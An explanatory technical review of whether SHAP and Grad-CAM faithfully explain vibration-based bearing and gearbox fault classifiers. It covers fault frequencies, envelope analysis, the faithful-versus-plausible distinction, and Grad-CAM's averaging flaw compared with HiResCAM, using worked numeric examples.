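# How far SHAP and Grad-CAM can be trusted to explain machine-fault classifiers

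## What is a fault classifier, and what would a faithful explanation of it say?

Condition monitoring means judging a machine's health from sensor readings while it runs. On rotating equipment such as motors, pumps, fans and gearboxes, the usual sensor is an accelerometer on the casing, which records vibration. A fault classifier is a trained model that assigns each recording to a class, such as healthy, inner-race fault or outer-race fault. Researchers study rolling bearings more than any other part. In a rolling bearing, balls or rollers run in tracks called races, between an outer ring that is usually fixed and an inner ring that turns with the shaft. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) estimates that factories make around 10 billion bearings a year and that operators replace roughly one billion, as a precaution or after a failure.

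Many fault classifiers are neural networks or ensembles of decision trees, and nobody can read from their parameters why a particular recording raised an alarm. Researchers therefore apply a second tool to the trained classifier to show which part of the signal led to the alarm. Two common choices are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory, and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which uses gradients inside a network to draw a heat map over the input. Whether to trust the result depends on whether the explanation correctly describes how the classifier reached its prediction, and on whether the classifier relies on real signs of the machine's condition. These are separate questions, because an explanation can accurately describe a classifier that relies on irrelevant features.

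### How a defect appears in the vibration

A pit in the outer race is a small break in the track under the balls. Each time a ball rolls over it, the impact makes the bearing and the parts around it ring at one of their natural frequencies, as a struck bell does. The ringing usually dies away within milliseconds, and then the next ball arrives. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, model this as a train of impulses i(t) that excites a linear system. Each impulse sets off the same response, h(t) = e^(−t/τ) cos(2π f_res t), a cosine at the resonance frequency f_res that fades at a rate set by τ. The sensor records the sum of these responses, plus noise.

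Such a signal has two frequencies. The resonance, often several thousand hertz, depends on the stiffness and mass of the structure and gives little indication of which part has failed. The impact rate, typically tens or hundreds per second, depends on where the damage is. Engineers call the resonance the carrier frequency and the impact rate the modulation frequency, terms borrowed from radio.

The impact rate for a given location is a characteristic fault frequency, and an engineer can calculate it in advance. For the outer race it is the ball pass frequency, outer (BPFO), and for the inner race the ball pass frequency, inner (BPFI):

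BPFO = (n/2) f_r (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

BPFI = (n/2) f_r (1 + (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f_r is the shaft's rotation rate, d is the ball diameter, D is the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the ball centres), and φ is the contact angle, which is zero when the load passes through the balls at right angles to the shaft.

A bearing with 9 balls, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, on a shaft turning at 30 Hz, has a BPFO of 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 Hz and a BPFI of 4.5 × 30 × 1.2 = 162 Hz. Balls that roll without slipping travel round the bearing at a little under half the shaft speed, here 12 turns a second, so the nine balls pass a fixed point on the outer race 9 × 12 = 108 times a second. The inner race makes 30 turns a second, 18 more than the balls, so a point on it meets a ball 9 × 18 = 162 times a second.

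These numbers hold for only one shaft speed. If the same shaft slows to 20 Hz, BPFI falls to 108 Hz, so the rate that indicated an outer-race fault at the original speed now indicates an inner-race fault. *Fusion of Quadratic Time-Frequency Analysis and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) treats the fault frequency as a function of time because it deals with machines whose speed varies. Real bearings also slip a little, so engineers allow for a deviation of up to about 2% from the calculated value.

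An inner-race defect turns with the shaft, so it moves in and out of the zone where the bearing carries its load. As *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) explains, the impacts grow and shrink once per turn, and the shaft frequency modulates the fault frequency. In the example, this adds peaks at 132 and 192 Hz, 30 Hz on either side of the 162 Hz fault frequency.

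The same reasoning applies to gears, but the arithmetic is simpler. A chipped tooth meshes once per revolution of its gear, so in a gear turning at 30 Hz it produces 30 impacts a second, on top of the steady vibration from the healthy teeth.

### Envelope analysis

It would be natural to compute the frequency spectrum of the recording and look for a peak at 108 Hz, but this usually fails. If the resonance lies near 3,000 Hz, the energy of the fault sits in a cluster of lines around 3,000 Hz, spaced 108 Hz apart, with very little at 108 Hz itself. *HUST bearing* (2023), which presents a public data set of bearing recordings, gives this as the reason for using envelope analysis, a procedure that recovers the slow outline of the signal and discards the fast oscillation inside it:

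1. Filter the recording to keep the band around the resonance. This step is optional, and raw signals often work well enough.
2. Apply the Hilbert transform, which shifts every frequency component by a quarter of a cycle. The original and the shifted copy together give the amplitude of the oscillation at each instant, and that amplitude over time is the envelope.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the envelope. The result is the envelope spectrum.
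4. Look for peaks at BPFO, BPFI and their multiples.

A healthy bearing shows no clear peaks at these frequencies, while a damaged one shows a series of them. The engineer reads the series as a whole because a single peak can match more than one fault. In the worked example, 324 Hz is both three times BPFO and twice BPFI.

A trained classifier can detect faults more accurately than envelope analysis. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* compares three neural networks with an automatic rule based on envelope analysis, using recordings from Paderborn University in Germany. The rule reports an outer-race fault when the share of envelope energy at BPFO and its multiples exceeds a threshold. The networks were trained on artificial damage at one shaft speed. On bearings with genuine wear, the rule found 75% of the faults, and 70% of its alarms were correct. The convolutional network found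 96% of the faults, and 99% of its alarms were correct.

At a shaft speed absent from the training data, the convolutional network's alarms were still 99% correct, but it found only 58% of the faults. The rule found 84% of the faults, and 66% of its alarms were correct. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because its threshold was retuned on each data set. Still, the network had clearly learned something other than the textbook procedure, and accuracy figures alone don't show what.

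### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest design, which is still common, reduces each recording to a few hand-made features. Root mean square (RMS) measures the overall level of vibration. Kurtosis measures how spiky the signal is. It is about 3 for random noise with a bell-curve distribution and higher when sharp impacts stand out. The features then go to a conventional model, such as a set of decision trees or a nearest-neighbour model. A nearest-neighbour model gives a new recording the class of the stored recordings most similar to it. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) reviews work by Brusa and colleagues, who used this design for medium-sized bearings. They used a nearest-neighbour model and a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary in the space of features. SHAP ranked skewness (the lopsidedness of the signal) and shape factor (RMS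 divided by mean absolute value) highest, and dropping features based on SHAP's ranking did little harm to accuracy.

Other designs leave the choice of features to the model. One turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing energy. A convolutional neural network then slides small learned filters across the image, where impacts appear as repeated bright stripes in the resonance band. This design is attractive partly because networks already trained on photographs need only some further training. Yoo and Jeong used it with VGG-19, a well-known image network, and explained the results with Grad-CAM, according to Maged, Haridy and Shen's 2024 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*.

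The remaining design feeds the raw signal into a network. Decker and colleagues trained one-dimensional versions of five image architectures this way, on the Paderborn recordings and on a benchmark from Case Western Reserve University, where experimenters had cut the defects into the bearings by electrical discharge. Their shorter Case Western segments held 3,000 samples at 48,000 samples a second, or one sixteenth of a second, in which the bearing in the worked example would produce fewer than seven outer-race impacts. All five architectures reached high accuracy on the Case Western data, but several did worse on Paderborn. Decker and colleagues were interested that networks of such different design often scored about the same, which left open whether they solved the task in the same way.

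### Post-hoc attribution

A post-hoc attribution, computed after training, gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to one prediction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, describe the aim as "assigning credit (or blame) to the input features". Researchers can instead build a model that people can read directly, but that restricts the design and may reduce accuracy, so many prefer to train without that restriction and explain the model later.

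*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) applies SHAP to a boosted-tree model of vibration levels in a dairy plant. It points out that a negative score means only that the feature pushed one particular result closer to "normal", relative to the model's average output. The feature may still help accuracy, and finding out whether it does requires removing it and measuring performance again.

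Attribution methods are either model-agnostic or model-specific, depending on what access they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a nearest-neighbour model as well as on a neural network. SHAP in its general form is model-agnostic. It replaces some features with values from reference recordings, known as background data, and measures how the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is also model-agnostic, and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many slightly altered copies of one recording. A model-specific method uses internals such as gradients or activations, so it works only for certain architectures. Grad-CAM is model-specific and needs a network with convolutional layers.

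The line between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is less clear in practice than in the definitions. SHAP has fast versions for particular models, such as TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of decision trees. It therefore helps to check which version a study used before attributing a result to "SHAP". *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) lists integrated gradients as model-agnostic, although the method needs the network's gradients.

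How common SHAP and Grad-CAM are depends on which literature one counts. Cummins and colleagues collected 102 articles on explainable predictive maintenance in a June 2023 search. Of these, 18 used Shapley values, 12 used LIME, and only 4 used Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM. *Enhancing Reliability Through Interpretability* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 205 papers on rotating machinery alone. It counted 60 publications up to the end of 2021 and 129 in the next two years, and described Grad-CAM as a cornerstone among post-hoc methods. Grad-CAM's greater prominence there probably reflects the models used. Predictive maintenance involves a lot of tabular data, such as temperatures and pressures, which Grad-CAM is not naturally suited to, whereas work on bearings and gearboxes relies heavily on convolutional networks. *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*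 (Maged, Haridy and colleagues, 2026) again found that SHAP and general feature-importance methods were the most widely used, with limited adoption of LIME.

Maintenance engineers have good reasons to want these tools. An alarm can require an expensive decision, perhaps to stop a production line and open a gearbox, and an engineer who cannot see the grounds for the alarm has to spend money confirming it by other means. Developers need explanations for debugging, because a model that is right for a bad reason looks the same on a test set as one that is right for a good reason. Operating conditions are also more varied than any training set. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) adds that technicians learn to reason about physical mechanisms, so their reluctance to accept a network's diagnosis is not irrational. The paper acknowledges that, for the fast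 versions of SHAP and Grad-CAM that would suit a factory, researchers still have to measure how accurate the explanations are and how they affect operators' confidence.

Users must also interpret an attribution before they can choose a repair. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes that turning a SHAP plot into a decision to replace a tool takes expertise that a typical machine shop may lack.

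### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, even if that makes no engineering sense. An explanation that matches what an engineer expects is plausible, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and complained that many authors conflate the two. The distinction applies to machine-fault classifiers with little change.

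The content of a faithful explanation depends on the classifier. For a nearest-neighbour model on hand-made features, it might attribute most of an outer-race alarm to high kurtosis. For a network on spectrograms, it would mark the times and frequencies on which the alarm depended, and for a network on raw vibration, the samples. A faithful explanation need not be sensible. In the dairy study, a readable model was trained alongside the boosted trees. Its scores for overall vibration level changed sign at about 0.5, which the paper attributes to the threshold used to set the labels. The scores faithfully describe a model that recovered the labelling rule, but they are not evidence that it learned anything about wear beyond that rule.

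The table uses the bearing from the worked example, which has a true outer-race fault and a BPFO of 108 Hz. One of the classifiers in the table relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data set but is not a sign of the fault.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier depends on the 108 Hz peak in the envelope spectrum, and the explanation marks that peak. | A bad model: a cooling fan happened to be running during every faulty recording, and the classifier depends on the fan's hum. The explanation marks the hum. |
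| **Unfaithful** | A good model: the classifier detects real faults from extra energy in the 3,000 Hz resonance band. The explanation marks the 108 Hz peak, which had no effect on the output. | The classifier depends on the 108 Hz peak, but the explanation marks the fan's hum, and the engineer discards a sound classifier. |

The faithful explanation of the bad model is the most useful entry in the table, because it shows that the classifier relies on the fan before anyone installs it. The plausible but false explanation of the good model is a problem even though the model's alarms are correct. A method that marks 108 Hz whatever the classifier does would also mark it for the fan classifier, and an engineer would then approve a model that fails when the fan is off. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and argue that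 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

An engineer who knows bearings can judge whether a heat map is plausible, but only a test on the model can show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Much of the fault-diagnosis literature still relies on inspection. Chen, Yuan and colleagues observe that work on feature importance typically uses visualisation to check whether the model has picked out features that match expert knowledge, and they warn that the pictures may not consistently reflect the real reasons for a decision.

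*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* computed attributions over the envelope spectrum for two classifiers, using the same recording of an outer-race fault. For the convolutional network, the scores concentrated on the spike at BPFO. The fully connected network missed the fault, and its scores fell on several peaks unrelated to any characteristic frequency. Both explanations may well be faithful, one to a good model and the other to a bad one. The test results fit that reading, since on genuine wear the convolutional network found 96% of the faults and the fully connected one only 64%. Because the recording was the same, the scores must depend on the model in some way and not on the signal alone, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

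An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a trial in which technicians catch more faults with heat maps would show that the heat maps are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

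Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the two disagree. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This seems the right standard for fault classifiers, because SHAP might be accurate enough for a small tree model on RMS and kurtosis but poor for a deep network on raw vibration, or good at one shaft speed and bad at another. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can give different results.

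## How does Grad-CAM work, and when does it highlight what the model ignored?

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presented the method as a way to explain networks that classify photographs. The method extends class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that end in a particular way. Grad-CAM runs on almost any convolutional network, but it keeps an averaging step that is exact only for the networks CAM works on. Many fault classifiers end differently, and their heat maps can peak at a place that had no effect on the prediction.

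### From the signal to the heat map

Each filter in a convolutional layer outputs a channel, a sequence of activations that record how strongly the filter responded at each position of the input. Pooling layers shorten the sequence, usually by keeping the larger of every two neighbouring values. After the last convolutional layer, the network combines all the channels into one raw score per class, and the softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

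For a vibration recording, Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the recording through the network and store the activations of the last convolutional layer. Write A_t^k for the activation of channel k at position t, where t runs from 1 to T.
2. Choose a class c, such as outer-race fault, and take its raw score s_c. Compute the gradient ∂s_c/∂A_t^k for every activation, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that activation rose.
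3. Average the gradients of each channel over all positions. This gives the channel a single weight, α_k = (1/T) Σ_t ∂s_c/∂A_t^k.
4. At each position, add up the activations of all channels, each multiplied by its channel's weight: Σ_k α_k A_t^k.
5. Replace negative totals with zero. This operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit).
6. Stretch the T values to the length of the recording by interpolation, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

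Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, but the dense layers that follow, in which every output depends on every input, do not preserve position. Grad-CAM also takes little computation, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The last step rescales every map to a maximum of 1, so a barely positive map looks as vivid as one based on strong evidence.

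### How averaging moves the peak

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single channel with four positions, and the activations are [2, 0, 0, 3]. A dense layer multiplies them by the weights [4, 0, 0, 0] and adds the results, so the score for an outer-race fault is 4 × 2 = 8. Because the fourth weight is 0, the score would still be 8 if the fourth activation were 300 instead of 3.

The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, here [4, 0, 0, 0], which average 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average and returns [2, 0, 0, 3]. The map peaks at the fourth position, so an engineer would conclude that the end of the recording raised the alarm, although only the beginning did.

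Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They proposed HiResCAM, a small change that skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the value at position t is Σ_k (∂s_c/∂A_t^k) A_t^k.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
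| Gradient of the score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| HiResCAM (activation × own gradient) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The HiResCAM values add up to 8, which is the score.

Averaging can also remove all the evidence from the map. If the activations are [2, 0, 0, 1] and the weights are [4, 0, 0, −5], the score is 8 − 5 = 3, which favours a fault, and all the support comes from the first position. But the average gradient is −0.25, so every total in step 4 is zero or negative and the ReLU leaves an empty map. Draelos and Carin explain that because Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by one number, the channel's part of the map must either copy or invert the pattern of its activations. Grad-CAM therefore cannot show that a filter's response counted for a fault in one place and against it in another.

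### Which networks are safe

The older method, CAM, requires a network that ends in global average pooling followed by a single dense layer. Global average pooling replaces each channel by its mean. With w_k for the weight of channel k, the score is then

s_c = Σ_k w_k × (1/T) Σ_t A_t^k

and the gradient with respect to any activation in channel k is w_k/T, whatever the position. Averaging a set of equal numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM return the same map. In the four-position example, global average pooling and a weight of 4 give a score of 4 × 5/4 = 5. Every gradient is 1, and both methods return [2, 0, 0, 3], which adds up to 5. This is the map that was wrong for the first network, and here it is right. Nobody can tell from the map alone which of the two networks produced it.

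The standard image networks ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end this way, but networks for fault diagnosis often don't. The classifier in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (Mey and Neufeld, 2022), which detects motor imbalance from vibration data, flattens its channels into one long list and passes the list through two dense layers. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks on spectrograms. Neither had global average pooling, and the larger one had dense layers of 256 and 126 units before its output layer. The earlier study by Yoo and Jeong adapted VGG-19 to spectrograms, and the standard VGG-19 has three dense layers.

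Flattening suits classifiers that take a spectrum as input, because position in a spectrum means frequency, and a peak at 108 Hz calls for a different diagnosis from a peak at 162 Hz. Global average pooling discards most of that information, while flattening gives every position its own weight. But Grad-CAM averages away the differences between those weights, so it is least reliable on the designs that suit spectra best.

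The network in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (Lu, Bray and colleagues, 2023) has a third kind of ending, global max pooling followed by one dense layer. Only the highest activation in each channel reaches the dense layer, so only that position has a non-zero gradient. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the channel, then highlights every position where the filter responded. If a channel peaks at BPFO and almost as strongly at twice BPFO, Grad-CAM will highlight both, although the network used only the first.

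### What HiResCAM's proof covers

Draelos and Carin prove their guarantee for HiResCAM maps computed at the last convolutional layer, in networks where that layer's output goes into exactly one dense layer. In these networks, the score is the sum of weight × activation over all channels and positions, plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. Each position in a HiResCAM map therefore shows the sum of that position's terms in the score.

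This guarantee is narrower than the word "faithful" may suggest. It applies to the raw score of one class and doesn't directly cover the probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. It applies to positions in the last convolutional layer, but not to individual samples of the original recording, because each activation in that layer depends on a whole window of samples. It also no longer holds if the network has a second dense layer. Draelos and Carin state this limit and recommend networks with a single dense layer for sensitive applications.

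With two dense layers, HiResCAM can assign zero to a position that the whole score depends on. Suppose the first layer computes u = ReLU(5 − A) from one activation A, and the second computes the score as 5 − u. If A is 8, then u is 0 and the score is 5. A slight change in A doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and HiResCAM assigns the position zero. Yet if A were 0, the score would fall to 0.

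Draelos and Carin also measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the locations the networks used, using photographs and two networks with one dense layer and no global average pooling. The distance was above zero for all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, because the proof shows that its map gives those locations. In a survey, 42 online workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For most classes they judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful method looked more plausible. For dogs, 53% of answers rated Grad-CAM more focused and 26% HiResCAM. Grad-CAM can also look less plausible than HiResCAM. On chest scans, it highlighted the heart and the body wall, suggesting that a network had used them to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

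### A network that is blind to part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network that provably could not use part of its input. They took VGG16, an image network with three dense layers, removed its last pooling layer, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its final activations to the first dense layer. They then trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each activation depends on a wide patch of the image, so the upper rows still carried information from well below the middle, and only the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the output. The masked network was still a realistic classifier, with a correct first guess for 66.5% of images, against 71.5% for the unmasked version.

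Each test image showed two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 images by splicing photographs and another 100 with an image generator. A faithful map would be dark in the blind zone, so they measured its brightness there as the square root of the summed squares of the map's values in that zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map.

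| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the square root of a share of the squared brightness, not a share of the total brightness. Grad-CAM's 22% therefore corresponds to roughly 5% of the squared brightness, and a map that was equally bright everywhere would score about 49%. Grad-CAM put most of its weight where the network could use it, but it still marked an animal that could not have affected the prediction. EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. It shows the dominant pattern in the activations without using the class score, so masking the later layers hardly affects it.

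Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients. Score-CAM weights each channel by how the output changes when the input is masked with that channel, and Ablation-CAM by how much the score falls when the channel is removed. Both fail about as often as Grad-CAM because they also give each channel a single weight, so better gradients would not fix the problem.

HiResCAM's perfect result follows from the masking, which makes the gradients of the lower rows exactly zero. The proof does not explain it, because it does not cover a network with three dense layers. HiResCAM's maps were also blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the prediction. Pixels in the 37% between could influence the prediction through the patches of the upper rows, but HiResCAM could not mark them.

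Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, pooling, and one dense layer whose weights to the lower half are zero. All other weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least a positive number proportional to the strength of the image patch there, even in the half that the network cannot use. Since the weights are centred on zero, the total before the ReLU is about as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU removes the negative cases, which makes the average positive. Because this is an average over random networks, a particular network may still leave a blind spot dark. Nothing in Grad-CAM's formula prevents the error, however, and it persists in the trained VGG.

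Grad-CAM passes a well-known test in which researchers randomise a network's weights and check whether the map changes. A map can pass this test and still highlight regions the model ignored, because the test only shows that the map depends on the weights.

### Coarse maps and fast impacts

In photographs the object is usually large, so a blurred map still points to it, but the signs of a bearing fault are short and close together. Suppose a network takes a raw signal sampled at 10,000 Hz and has seven pooling layers, each halving the length. One activation in the last layer then covers 2^7 = 128 samples, or 12.8 ms. Impacts at 125 Hz arrive every 8 ms, so each activation covers one or two of them. Interpolation smooths the map but adds no detail. The map can't show whether the network used the impacts or the quiet intervals between them, and it can't show any repetition faster than about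 39 Hz.

Spectrograms have the same difficulty in two dimensions. Liefstingh and colleagues turned half a second of signal, covering 0 to 6,000 Hz, into 112 × 112-pixel images, and the Grad-CAM map of their simpler network had 37 × 37 cells. Each cell covers about 13.5 ms and 162 Hz, which is fine enough to show the resonance bands that the maps highlighted but too coarse to separate spectral lines 108 Hz apart.

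Computing the map at an earlier layer, after five poolings instead of seven, would shorten each step to 3.2 ms, which is short enough to separate the impacts. But Grad-CAM gets worse at earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that its maps distinguish less well between classes there, and Lu and colleagues chose the last layer for their bearing classifier because the maps from later blocks were less noisy.

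Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured how Grad-CAM's maps worsen in shallower layers, using 2,000 photographs and a VGG-16 network. They kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest, blurred the rest, and recorded the drop in the network's confidence, which should be small if the map is good. Grad-CAM's average drop was 44.5% at the deepest of three pooling layers, 72.9% at the next and 83.8% at the shallowest. Blurred images differ from the network's training data, so the absolute figures deserve some caution, but the trend is steep. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per channel. In an early layer, one filter responds to both relevant and irrelevant parts of the image, and a shared weight cannot separate them. Layer-CAM, which gives each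 position its own weight, worsened much less, with its average drop rising from 24.3% to 30.8%.

The paper's own method, FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM), starts from the weighted channels of the last layer and passes the importance back layer by layer to finer resolutions. When combined with Grad-CAM, it kept the drop below 20% at all three layers. In fault diagnosis, FG-CAM can also refer to a different method, frequency-domain Grad-CAM.

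*Multilayer Grad-CAM* comes from fault-diagnosis research and addresses the loss of resolution in Grad-CAM maps of vibration signals as networks get deeper. As Maged and colleagues describe it, the method computes maps at several layers and adds them with a weight for each layer. In experiments it emphasised repeated impulses in the time domain and characteristic fault frequencies in the frequency domain. This makes the maps more plausible, but it is less clear that they are more faithful, since the finer detail comes from the earlier layers, where Qiu and colleagues found Grad-CAM least reliable.

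Frequency-domain variants of Grad-CAM show which frequencies matter to a classifier. In work reviewed by Maged and colleagues, Kim and colleagues trained a network on raw signals from linear motion guides, the rails that carry moving parts in machine tools, and used frequency-domain Grad-CAM to show which frequencies its decisions depended on. They later extended the method to three-axis sensors, using separate groups of filters so that the map could show the important frequencies for each axis. Gwak and colleagues combined the same kind of map with a direct test, changing the power at chosen frequencies in the input and observing how the classifier's decision boundary moved. This test matters more for faithfulness than the map does, because it changes the model's input and does not rely on the map alone.

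### Blank maps for confident predictions

Grad-CAM can also fail to produce a map. In *An explainable intelligence fault diagnosis framework for rotating machinery*, Yang, Karimi and Gelman (2023) report this for an ordinary convolutional network on recordings from a gearbox with early surface damage to its teeth. Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives, gave only a coarse location. They attribute this to saturation, where the output has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes.

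One source of saturation is the softmax. If the gradient starts from the probability p of a class, it includes the slope of the softmax with respect to that class's raw score, which is p(1 − p). This slope falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, and at still higher confidence rounding errors dominate. Every channel weight then shrinks towards zero, and the rescaling step divides one tiny number by another. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reported this effect on images, where Grad-CAM maps went dark as the network's output approached 1. Fault classifiers are especially prone to it because they are often almost perfectly accurate and very confident on laboratory data. Mey and Neufeld's network, for example, reached 99.66% accuracy on the imbalance data.

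Mey and Neufeld's remedy was label smoothing. They replaced the training targets 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95, so training no longer pushed the network's confidence above 95%. At p = 0.95 the slope is 0.0475, which is small but usable. An engineer with a finished classifier would have to retrain it to use label smoothing, and the explanation would then describe the new network.

Taking the gradient from the raw class score, as Selvaraju and colleagues originally defined Grad-CAM, avoids the softmax without any retraining. A study that reports blank maps for confident predictions may have taken the gradient from the softmax output instead. However, evidence that raises the raw scores of all classes equally will appear on the map even though it doesn't affect the diagnosis. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proposes a combined quantity, the Residual Softmax Target-Class score,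 to avoid both problems.

Saturation can also arise inside the network, as in the example with two dense layers above, and changing the starting point doesn't help there. *Score-CAM* (2019) points out that nonzero weights can also mislead. In one of its examples, the channel that Grad-CAM weighted most raised the target score least when the network received only the corresponding part of the image. Score-CAM therefore measures each channel's effect directly, which requires one run of the network per channel, often hundreds in all. Yang and colleagues used a smoothed form that adds random noise to each channel and averages the results. This approach solves the problem of blank maps but still assigns one weight to each channel, so the blind-zone problem remains.

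### Evidence against a fault

The ReLU in step 5 discards negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that in photographs, negative pixels probably belong to other objects, and they found that maps without the ReLU located the chosen object less well. This supports using it to find objects, but an engineer checking a diagnosis may need the totals it discards.

In the earlier example with weights [4, 0, 0, −5], the full HiResCAM result is [8, 0, 0, −5]. From the negative value, the engineer can see that the alarm was narrowly decided and which part of the signal counted against it. After the ReLU, the map is [8, 0, 0, 0], and there appears to be no evidence against the alarm. Lu and colleagues leave the ReLU out of their formula for bearing faults, so "Grad-CAM" can mean different calculations in different papers.

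The healthy class is especially hard to explain, because a network may recognise a healthy machine by the absence of impacts, and a map of positive evidence has no obvious place to mark an absence. Mey and Neufeld saw a similar problem in artificial signals whose two classes differed only in a known distortion. For the distorted class, Grad-CAM marked the harmonics that the distortion created but not two irrelevant tones. For the normal class, it highlighted regions that seemed to carry no information about the class. Their network ends in two dense layers, so the map may have been wrong, but the network may also have used those regions.

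### Recent work on faithfulness

Cai gives a theoretical account of why Grad-CAM works when it does. He treats the positions in the last convolutional layer as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the class score, and gives each position its Shapley value, the same measure of fair share that SHAP uses. If a linear approximation to the network is accurate enough, a position's Shapley value is its activations times their gradients, summed over channels, which is what HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's gradients with their average, and the two methods give the same result just before global average pooling. Where the later layers are nonlinear, even HiResCAM is only as good as the linear approximation. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds second derivatives to capture some of the curvature, and he reports that this usually improved the maps across 12 image networks.

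Experiments on images give mixed results. Two 2026 studies used the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and track the network's confidence. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random ordering, scoring 0.888 against 0.605 on insertion and 0.081 against 0.211 on deletion, where lower is better. The margin was smaller in *AgroVisNet*, which classifies plant diseases from leaves. One of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.925 on insertion and the other 0.932, against 0.902 for a random ordering.

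The difference probably comes more from the task than from the method. A hand occupies part of a picture, while the leaf network uses evidence spread over the whole leaf, so almost any set of pixels will restore the prediction. A steady vibration recording is like the leaf because every stretch contains similar impacts. A time-domain map could therefore score little better than chance on such a test even if it were accurate, and a high score would be weak evidence of accuracy.

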